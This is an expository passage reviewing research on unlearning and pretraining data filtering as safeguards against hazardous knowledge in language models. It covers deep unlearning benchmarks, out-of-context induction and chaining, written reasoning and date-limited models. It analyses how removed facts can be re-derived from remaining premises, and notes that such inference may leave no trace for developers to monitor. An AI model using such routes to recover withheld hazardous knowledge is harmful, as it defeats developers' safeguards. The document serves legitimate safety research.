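Wu and colleagues considered testing on a real database but found the available ones noisy and incomplete. For example, a database might list country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. So they generated a family network of 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for inferring relationships. They then fine-tuned four language models until the models had memorised the facts.

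The researchers chose 55 family facts and tried to make a model unlearn them one at a time with four methods. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step to raise the model's error on the target fact. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the target less likely but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. "Who's Harry Potter" also uses an overtrained copy, but adjusts next-token probabilities instead of the weights.

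Each method has a setting for how strongly it unlearns. The table gives the average accuracy at settings where recall reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

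In the best result, 0.77, the model lost 23% of the other facts, or roughly 160, in order to forget one. Even that did not guarantee success, because a recall of 0.8 on a ten-fact blocking set leaves two of those facts in place, and the target can still be derived. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so most of the damage came from removing the facts that support it.

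The damage was also uneven. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Many of the lost facts were therefore closely related to the target fact, even though blocking it did not require removing them. The three more effective methods did better on the larger models, which Wu and colleagues tentatively attributed to those models better capturing how the facts were related. All four models had at most eight billion weights, which was small even by 2024 standards.

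### Results from 2026

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested deep unlearning on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which have about 27 and 31 billion parameters. They treated a derivation as a chain of facts connecting the two entities in the target fact. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both. They scored each fact by the model's confidence in it, then looked for the set with the lowest total score whose removal would break every chain. Restricting derivations to chains makes this much easier to compute because it becomes a minimum-cut problem, for which efficient algorithms exist. Because high-confidence facts scored higher, the method tended to spare them.

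The researchers built a reference collection of 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model, they targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting chains among those it answered correctly. They compared removing only the targets, the targets plus a minimum cut, and the targets plus all the support their search had found. The results below are for gradient ascent, one of five methods they tried. A chain score of 1 means every supporting chain contained a fact the model no longer answered correctly.

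| Model and facts removed | Number of facts | Chain score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.799 | 0.885 |
| Qwen, targets and cut | 236 | 0.926 | 0.745 |
| Qwen, targets and all support | 616 | 0.963 | 0.707 |
| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Gemma, targets and cut | 232 | 0.690 | 0.905 |
| Gemma, targets and all support | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

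Gemma was badly damaged when it got its perfect chain score. None of its answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same, and its score on a reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero. Since any wrong answer counts as a broken chain, a model that gets everything wrong scores 1. Gemma's general knowledge score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738, on a test that ranks ready-made answers by probability. Part of the damage may therefore have been to its ability to give answers, with much of its knowledge still in place.

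The minimum cut avoided this collapse, but it reduced neighbouring knowledge on Qwen nearly as much as removing all the support did, and it left many chains working on Gemma. Larger requests were also harder. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, the chain score fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect gaps in the search. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains for the 100 targets, compared with 2,794 in the reference collection, and the cut cannot account for chains the search missed.

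*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests unlearning with multi-hop questions, which need several facts to answer. It scores forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher scores when a model reproduces less of the correct answer. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.074 on direct questions and 0.112 on multi-hop ones. After NPO, it scored 0.635 and 0.406, so the model had forgotten less when the question was indirect. The paper's own method scored 1.000 on both, but only 0.725 on inverse questions, which reverse a removed fact, such as asking who Xavier's wife is after removing who Camila's husband is. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the multi-hop score was already 0.582 before unlearning, so a high score afterwards is weaker evidence of forgetting.

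The form of the question can matter even more than this. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared direct questions with six kinds of reasoning. One recent method, PALU, cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 80.4% on direct questions and by 67.4% on chained reasoning, but accuracy rose by 0.9% when the model had to reason backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. Gradient ascent cut accuracy by 84.0% on that backward reasoning but by only 7.4% on questions that required eliminating alternatives. The researchers also found a trade-off between removing knowledge and preserving general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with facts from Wikidata, PALU roughly halved the model's reasoning score, while another method, RMU, preserved 99.2% of that score but did not remove the target knowledge effectively.

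Many of these questions have the model use the target fact to reach another answer instead of rebuilding it. Qian and colleagues mention a model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. This suggests that the nationality was still stored or the model had learned the continent separately. It is weaker evidence that the model could work out a fact it had never learned.

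### From unlearning to filtering

These definitions also apply to a filtered corpus. F is the set of facts that the remaining documents state, and U is the set of facts that filtering removes from the corpus entirely. Deleting a document adds a fact to U only if no other document states that fact. R is the set of inferences available to the model or to someone using it. Whether a model makes such inferences by itself during training is a separate, empirical question.

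Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) give a definition closer to filtering in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*. Their "support closure" contains the training examples that directly state the target, plus any example whose removal before retraining would make the target harder to recover by at least a chosen amount. Computing it exactly would require retraining the model for every example, which is infeasible, so they estimate it from similarities between examples. In one test on GPT-2 Medium, using the estimate reduced the share of recovery prompts that brought back the target by 46 percentage points, to 47%.

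Testing one example at a time also overlooks duplicates. If the parish register and the family Bible both name Anna as Boris's mother, removing either one alone makes little difference, so the support closure may omit both. A developer would have to test groups of documents together, and the number of possible groups is enormous.

The success rates of unlearning do not predict those of filtering. Wu and colleagues note that deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten, yet their methods removed well over a hundred. The excess came from editing weights that also store other knowledge. A filter avoids this damage because it acts before training and does not edit weights, but each document it deletes also contains unrelated facts. The 23% loss in 2024 and Gemma's collapse in 2026 are therefore poor predictors of the losses filtering would cause. A filtered model that was never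 trained on the target also has no trace of it to suppress.

The need to remove additional facts does carry over. In the Qwen experiment, breaking each chain once meant removing 136 supporting facts in addition to the 100 targets, while erasing all the support took out 516. In science, even the smallest cut may remove a lot of useful knowledge, because the premises of a dangerous conclusion can also be premises of ordinary chemistry or medicine. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all knowledge of high school chemistry so that a model could not produce hazardous knowledge derived from it, and judges this "likely overbroad". *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) similarly identifies knowledge with both good and bad uses as a particular difficulty for unlearning.

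### Uncertain and open-ended rules

Deductive closure gives a yes-or-no answer because its rules have no exceptions, but even rules about family relationships can have them. If Xavier had Wyatt with someone else, he could be married to Camila without Camila being Wyatt's mother. Two of the rules that Wu and colleagues print would also classify a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, probably because of a mistake in the lettering.

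A fixed list of rules also misses reasonable guesses. Suppose a developer removes the target fact, that Camila is Wyatt Ross's mother, and the fact that Xavier Ross is his father. None of the printed rules for parenthood uses surnames, so the target can't be derived from them. But people in the dataset almost always have their father's surname, so someone who knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that there is a boy called Wyatt Ross might well guess that Wyatt is her son.

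In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) replaced fixed rules with a judgement of how strongly the remaining facts support the target. They count a target as unlearned if that support is no higher than a chosen limit. For each of two models, they took 200 targets from an encyclopaedic database and looked for supporting facts within three steps. A stronger language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how well those facts supported the target. In most settings, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this measure than by a test of the target alone.

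One of their target facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The edited model no longer gave this fact with confidence, but it still linked the firm with a property company called Brookfield and identified that company as the building's owner. The rating model inferred the target from these two facts. They make the target plausible but don't prove it, because Brookfield could own a building that another firm designed.

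Wei and colleagues compared the ratings with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The disagreements are informative. The students sometimes missed a route when there were 50 to 100 supporting facts, and the rating model sometimes overlooked an inference that took several steps. It can therefore be hard to tell what follows even when all the relevant facts fit on a page. (Wei and colleagues also report a figure called recall, but theirs is the share of supporting facts that survive unlearning, so a lower value is better.)

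Neither approach fully captures scientific reasoning. Uncertainty grows with each step of an argument. If five independent steps each hold with probability 0.9, all five hold with probability 0.59. Nobody can list all the rules a good scientist might use, and many useful relations have no single answer. Dahal and colleagues reported their multi-hop results for relations such as "capital of", which usually have one correct answer. They left out looser relations such as "used for" because multi-hop reasoning over them was unreliable. The benchmarks therefore cover the kind of knowledge for which deduction works best.

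Whether a conclusion is blocked therefore depends on which inference rules the reasoner can use. Adding rules can enlarge the closure but never shrink it, so a blocking set that works against a weak reasoner may fail against a stronger one that uses the same documents.

### Derivable and arbitrary facts

A fact is derivable if it follows from other facts in the corpus under the rules, and arbitrary relative to those rules if it does not. The 48 rules in the 2024 experiment yield family relationships but never birth years, so a birth year is arbitrary. To withhold the fact that Sloane Lee was born in 1908, a developer only has to remove every statement of it, so the minimal blocking set is the fact itself.

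The difference is partly one of precision. Wu and colleagues generated each child's birth year from the mother's, so anyone who knows when Sloane's mother was born can estimate Sloane's birth year, but only to within a couple of decades. Measured values in science are often similar. Suppose a laboratory invents an alloy and finds that it melts at 1,247 °C. A chemist might estimate a range from the melting points of its ingredients and of related alloys, and might narrow it with a good physical model, but would probably still need a measurement to get the last few degrees.

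A long exact sequence is an even clearer case. There are 10^100 possible strings of 100 decimal digits, and if one was generated at random, knowing what it is for does not help to reconstruct it. Sequences with some structure are easier to reconstruct. For example, an editor with several versions of an old ballad can restore much of a lost version, but is unlikely to get every word right.

Filtering is best suited to arbitrary facts. If every copy is gone, the exact value can't be inferred from the remaining text, so the main danger is a missed document. Recall over documents is then informative, provided that the target class includes every form in which the fact appears, which can be hard to ensure. Khan and colleagues give the example of a company's plan to buy another for $850 million. Deleting the plan is not enough if another text describes the company's largest investment of the year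 as worth about $850 million.

For a derivable fact, recall is much less informative, because it leaves out the premises.

Experiments can supply facts that the remaining text does not imply. No text implies the alloy's exact melting point, but anyone with the alloy, a furnace and a thermometer can measure it, and a model without the value might still explain how. An experiment can also settle a guess that the literature leaves open, as the fish oil trial did in part for Swanson's hypothesis. Filtering can therefore keep an exact value out of a model without keeping it from a user who can run the test. The protection it gives depends on how difficult and expensive the test is.

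Most practical knowledge contains both kinds of fact. A recipe for the invented alloy might combine general principles of metallurgy, which a capable reader could derive, with one exact temperature that somebody found by trial and error. If every workable recipe needs that temperature and only a dozen documents contain it, deleting those documents prevents readers from reconstructing the recipe, and the textbooks can stay. If any temperature within 50 degrees would work, a reader could estimate it from the textbooks, so the deletion would achieve little.

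## Joining facts from separate training documents

The fact about the grandmother follows from the parish register and the school form together, but a model trained on both documents may never infer it. The model can learn to predict each document without connecting the two.

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that the model saw in training but not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, also requires that the model not write out its reasoning. In his example, a user asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and the model immediately answers Camilo José Cela. If the model first wrote "1989", the intermediate fact would be in its context and the answer would not count. The broader definition suits filtering better, because someone who wants the withheld knowledge does not care whether the model wrote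 out its reasoning.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment. Researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, including that it speaks German. When they prompted the model as that chatbot, it answered in German.

One form of out-of-context reasoning is induction, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many observations that are each too weak to reveal it. Another is chaining, in which a model joins facts it learned separately, as in the family tree example.

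### Inferring a hidden fact from many observations

*Connecting the Dots* examines whether a model could infer censored knowledge from the hints left in its training data. Each experiment starts with a hidden value, z. One procedure generates training documents that depend on z, and another generates test questions that also depend on z but take a different form. The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions without any of the documents in the prompt. To do well, the model must have learned z. The paper applies this design to five tasks.

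| Task | Example of hidden information | Content of one training document | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | "City 50337" is Paris | Its distance or direction from another city | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | The result of one flip | How likely is this coin to land heads? |
| Functions | A function divides by 3 and rounds down | One input and its output | What does this function compute? |
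| Mixture of functions | Two unnamed functions produce the data | Three inputs and outputs from one of them | Which functions produce the data? |
| Parity learning | Each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of some variables is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? |

For the locations task, the researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a numbered label. They compared each place with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a model could not pick a close neighbour. Each comparison produced a distance and a compass direction, each written in five phrasings, for 5,000 statements per place. Another 45 compared the hidden places with one another or with themselves, bringing the total to 5,045 per place. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded the results to the nearest hundred, to prevent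 exact matches with distances the model had already memorised.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with different labels, comparison cities and phrasings each time. They then asked the fine-tuned models which city each label stood for, which country it was in and what people commonly ate there. Some questions were open-ended, and others were multiple choice with five options.

A model might often answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To account for this in the open questions, the researchers shuffled the prompts and measured how often the model gave a particular answer regardless of which label they asked about. A model that always named one of the five cities would average 20% on this baseline. The researchers used the untrained model's score as the baseline for multiple-choice questions, but not for open ones, which it usually refused to answer.

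The fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. When the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, the models gave the correct food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. The food question takes an extra step because the model has to link the label to a country and then to that country's cooking.

The models did have some help, because every prompt, in training and in testing, stated that the labels encoded real cities and that the model had access to their names. The models only had to work out which familiar city each label meant.

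### Prompts, larger models and failures

The researchers also tried putting the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Without written reasoning, the model essentially failed on the city, coin and parity tasks, and increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. GPT-4o did better on the city task, but still worse than the fine-tuned models. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden values during training rather than by recalling individual examples when they answered. If so, the inference leaves no written trace that a developer could monitor.

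The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of relevant documents on tasks the researchers chose to demonstrate it. The comparison therefore does not show that models generally learn more from training than from a prompt.

GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers used to compare them. In the cities task, GPT-4's typical error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data but still did better on the test questions, so a closer fit to the training data cannot explain those gains. The result suggests larger models are better at this kind of induction, although OpenAI may also have built or fine-tuned the two models differently.

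A model's existing bias toward certain answers could override the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers therefore used only large, well-known cities, so the 56% applies to answers the model was already likely to give.

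Other failures were harder to explain. GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition of the function x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned x + 5, which it often defined as x + 2 or x + 3. It did learn x + 883 in a separate experiment. It was also weak at combining functions it had inferred, exceeding the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another.

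The coin task shows that a model can acquire information without being able to state it. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. When the researchers asked which of the two a coin was, every model favoured 80%, so the answer alone didn't reveal which coin a model had been trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly, which allowed the researchers to identify the training data of 22 out of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

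The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to perform such induction in safety-relevant contexts. Later experiments extended this induction to conclusions that were not attached to a label. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites one in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names led it to act more generally as if it came from that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes another, in which models trained to choose risky options later described themselves as risky. These conclusions concern the role or character a model adopts, so they are only indirect evidence that a model could infer a missing technical fact.

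### Chaining two separately learned facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested questions that take two steps to answer, using 693 invented trios of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering where Russ's spouse was born requires first identifying Hay, then recalling Hay's birthplace.

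The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the individual facts. For 450 trios, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without the steps shown. They then asked the models the combined question about the other 243 trios.

All four models learned the individual facts. Their accuracy on the new questions was good when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models, where the probability of every answer was also visible, the correct answer was about as likely as answers taken at random from other questions.

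One possible cause is the order in which a model looks up facts. A model passes text through a stack of layers, so it can chain two facts internally only if it looks up the first in an earlier layer than the second. If models stored facts in random layers, the order would still be right about half the time. The researchers forced one open model to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later layers, but its immediate answers did not improve.

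Balesni and colleagues suggest another cause. "Hay" is the output when a model learns whom Russ married, but the input when it learns where Hay was born. The model may represent the name differently in these two roles, so that it can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second. Writing the name down would solve this, because the written word becomes an input.

The models could answer immediately when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. A local history that contains both family tree facts may therefore be a greater risk than two separate records.

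A model could also combine facts from separate sources if it already knew one of them. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B Instruct new facts linking fictional people to real things, such as one person's favourite programming language, Scala. They relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second fact, such as who created Scala. Across 17 small datasets, the model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones. Without writing out any steps, it answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts, roughly a third of the 64% or so it would have answered if it had always combined the facts it knew.

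An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, but the current one concludes that models can chain facts internally and warns that an apparent inability to do so may be a product of the experiment. Filtering often leaves the easier case, where a model has to connect a specialised fact from a few documents with general knowledge that appears in thousands.

A model may also answer a question about real people correctly without joining facts, because it has seen the answer or because the name in the question often appeared with the name in the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions for which the two names might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues cite this work as evidence that memorisation accounts for much, but not all, of the performance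 on such questions.

### Facts learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning might store facts in a way that makes them unusually hard to combine. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by pretraining small models from scratch. Their corpus described 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For some people, the corpus also contained text that combined two facts, for instance by giving the birthday of a person's friend. The other people appeared only in individual biographies.

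In the test without combined text, the models recalled up to 97% of the individual facts about people in the second group but correctly answered only about 1% of the two-step questions about them. Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. Adding combined text about the first group raised accuracy on two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for the second group stayed at 1–2%. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at a similar level for both groups.

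The 76% may partly reflect recall. The added text helped only when some of it stated the combined fact without naming the person in the middle, and that text may have contained the answer to the test question. The equivalent in a filtered corpus would be a document that states where Clara's grandmother was born. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations specific to those people instead of a general method for combining facts.

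Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can answer such questions in one step only if it has seen combined facts about the individual in pretraining. The result with familiar facts suggests that this is too strong as a general rule. Llama could sometimes name the creator of Scala when asked about the fictional person who liked the language, even though that person had never appeared in a text that combined the two facts. This is likely because Scala itself had appeared in many different contexts, whereas the people linking the facts in Karmim and colleagues' questions were as obscure as everyone else in the study. The study also does not settle whether long natural documents, which often mention related facts together, could provide the practice in combining facts that the model lacked.

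Current frontier models may not have the same difficulty. Evans describes recent blog posts by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update on earlier research into multi-step reasoning without written steps. A developer should therefore not treat small models' failures as evidence that a frontier model cannot combine facts internally.

### Written reasoning

The experiments on hidden cities and on pretrained biographies did not allow models to write out their reasoning. Reasoning models do this routinely, and users can ask other models to do it. Models that failed to chain two new facts when answering immediately could usually do so with written steps, so this failure is a weak safeguard against someone who wants the conclusion.

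A model still has to learn to use its facts in this way. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether practice on some facts transfers to others in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. In one experiment, they built a world of 32 people connected by 32 kinds of relationship. The training data stated every relationship individually, but only some also appeared in worked examples that followed a chain from person to person. Each test question required at least one relationship that no worked example had used.

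In every setting shown, a mixture of individual facts and worked examples produced better results than either alone. Accuracy fell as the researchers withheld more relationships from the worked examples. The models were small and the world they learned about was tidy, but the results point to a weakness in filtering. A filter might leave a hazardous subject's premises only as isolated statements, while the model learns from worked examples about mathematics or family trees how to chain facts together. Huang and colleagues note that developers have started adding reasoning or instruction data before the fine-tuning stage, including in the open models Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano.

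Written reasoning can improve a model's answers even when the question doesn't require combining facts. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers to each factual question and measured the share of questions that each model answered correctly at least once. Reasoning increased this share for every model, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one test. About 90% of the questions on that test needed only one fact. The more complex questions did not benefit more than the simple ones, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

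Some of the gain came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think.", accuracy on single attempts rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Recalling related facts also helped the model retrieve the answer, but reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. With reasoning, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly, and 5–15% of the facts they had not stored. They may have worked out some of the unstored facts and guessed others. The paper describes better recall as the simpler explanation for most of the gain, because its questions did not require deduction.

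These results make tests of a filtered model harder to interpret. If the model answers a hazardous question only after written reasoning, it may have combined harmless facts (compositional leakage), or it may have recalled a document that the filter missed and that it couldn't recall without reasoning. Even a written derivation is only weak evidence of leakage, because stating the related facts may mainly have helped the model recall a stored answer.

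Later training can also make existing knowledge more accessible. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) rewarded the model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score for exact answers on HotpotQA, a separate collection of questions that often require several facts, rose by 9.5%. The gain on the paper's other measure was only 2.1%, so some of the improvement may have been in how the model phrased its answers. Even so, a developer who tests a filtered model before such training cannot assume the result will still hold afterwards.

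### From clean experiments to a real corpus

All 25,225 training examples in the city experiment concerned a hidden place. If 5,045 relevant statements were instead spread through a corpus of 410 million documents, one per document, about one document in 81,000 would contain one. The examples also always used the same label for the same place. In a real corpus, authors may use different names for the same thing, or may not realise that their observations are connected.

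The figure of 5,045 counts each statement in five phrasings, so it represents only about 1,000 distinct statements, and the researchers did not try to find the minimum needed. A well-studied scientific subject could easily have more than 1,000. *Connecting the Dots* also notes that the diversity of pretraining data might help a model infer hidden facts, although irrelevant documents could make it harder.

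The errors in the city data were random and small, so they tended to cancel out, but errors in published work can be systematic because authors repeat one another's mistakes. Models can partly correct for this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more information from sources that other training data had confirmed than from sources it had contradicted. Models can't do this if nothing in the corpus shows which source is right.

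Models can struggle with fragmentary evidence even when all of it is in the prompt. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested models on messy material from everyday life and found that they often relied on conspicuous details and missed the underlying structure. In one case, Gemini-3.1-Pro confused the people who initiated actions with those who had the authority to decide. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and the test did not involve facts learned in training, but the results suggest that clean puzzles overstate what models can infer from realistic material.

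The hidden facts in these experiments were also simple. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to connect it with a new label. A hazardous method may have many parts that must all be correct and in the right order. Of the five tasks, the mixture of functions comes closest to this, because the model had to identify two functions without a label for either. It did better than the baseline but performed poorly in absolute terms. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues also found, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that performance changed with the complexity of the task in simpler tests of facts about order and inclusion.

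A model that infers a missing fact may get it wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models deduce implications by associating concepts, and that this single mechanism produces both correct and false generalisations from new facts. An expert could discard the false ones, but a beginner may be unable to identify them, so unreliable inference protects better against misuse by beginners than by experts.

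Two-step questions also specify the steps needed to answer them, which hazardous questions usually do not. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" names both relationships, so the model only has to look up the facts in order. Someone who asks how to make an invented alloy does not name the intermediate steps, so the model has to decide which of the many facts it has learned are relevant. The city experiment does not specify the steps either, but its answer is a single name that the model already knows. Neither experiment tests whether a model can work out a long series of steps to an answer it has never seen. A user who knows some of the steps can make the task easier by asking for one at a time.

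## Working out missing knowledge from general science

A filter can also leave a model with no clues about the missing item. Suppose a developer deletes every document that mentions sundials or describes telling the time from a shadow. Astronomy textbooks in the corpus still explain that the Earth turns once every 24 hours, and mathematics textbooks still cover angles and projections. A good reasoner could invent the sundial from these. A rod parallel to the Earth's axis casts a shadow that turns 15 degrees an hour on a plate at right angles to the rod. On level ground the hour marks are unevenly spaced, and each one makes an angle θ with the noon line:

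tan θ = sin(latitude) × tan(15° × hours from noon)

At a latitude of 50 degrees, the mark for three o'clock is therefore about 37 degrees from the noon line.

Working out missing knowledge from general science is harder than joining scattered facts. A reader can see that the parish register and the school form belong together because both name Boris, but nothing in a trigonometry textbook points to clocks. A model would have to generate the idea of using a shadow, pick a few principles out of the thousands it has learned, and complete the derivation without a mistake. The formula follows from astronomy and geometry, but so do countless consequences that nobody needs, so a model may never find it.

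### Deriving and inventing

Someone who asks where to put a sundial's hour marks has already thought of the sundial, so the model only has to do the geometry. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind similarly distinguishes deriving consequences from inventing premises. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in calculating the three o'clock mark. Induction infers a rule from examples, as GPT-3.5 did when it worked out a function from its inputs and outputs. Abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation.

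Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had too little data to infer the theory by induction, and he could not have deduced its premises because deduction starts from premises. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences if given Einstein's premises, but could not come up with the premises itself.

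This is a philosophical argument with one historical case, and developers of language models may still prove it wrong. Even if it is right, it offers limited reassurance about filtering. The sundial requires no new law of nature, and many techniques that a filter might remove also apply principles found in ordinary textbooks. A model good only at deduction might still work out those techniques if the user supplies the goal.

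### Models with a cutoff date

A date-limited model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, offers a harmless way to test whether a model can invent something it has never read about. Later discoveries should be missing from its training text, but researchers know them and can use them to check the model's answers. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested giving a model only the knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*.

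*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

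Talkie performed about as well as its twin on core language and number tasks, but worse on tests of knowledge. Excluding questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that differences in subject matter and poor transcription account for much of the rest. Every page had to be converted from print, and in their experiments, text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of human transcriptions for the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70%.

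The researchers also tested whether models could learn Python, a programming language created decades after talkie's cutoff. They trained pairs of vintage and modern models of different sizes. They showed each model a few example programs in its prompt, gave it 100 attempts at each new problem, and counted the problems it solved at least once. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

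All the correct programs from the vintage models were simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might also be luck, since a model with 100 attempts has many chances to make the right one-character change.

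The prompt also supplied the basics of the language, so the test measures learning from examples at least as much as reasoning from general principles. The test is still relevant to filtering because a user can supply examples too. The steady improvement is more informative than the low scores, but Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

### A physics test for a pre-1900 model

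Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried something closer to Hassabis's suggestion. He trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, hoping it would produce ideas from quantum mechanics and relativity. As 张 describes, Hla prompted the model with physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's lift thought experiment, which illustrates that someone inside a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

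The model occasionally gave an interesting answer. When asked about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and it often imitated the wording of old scientific texts without showing that it understood how the phenomena were related.

Hla had doubts about the grading and about how much modern models had helped his, and both are serious problems. A grader who knows quantum theory may read it into a vague sentence about pulses. The idea that light consists of particles also goes back to Newton's time, so the model could have adapted an old theory from its corpus.

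Using modern models for fine-tuning can introduce later ideas. As Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913*, Hla's model learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. The prompts also supplied the lift thought experiment, which Einstein had to think of himself, so the model only had to draw a conclusion from it.

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on a corpus of 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913. To keep modern language out of the fine-tuning data, they drew every answer from a historical passage and allowed only words found in that passage, plus a short list of common function words. They did not test whether the model could make discoveries.

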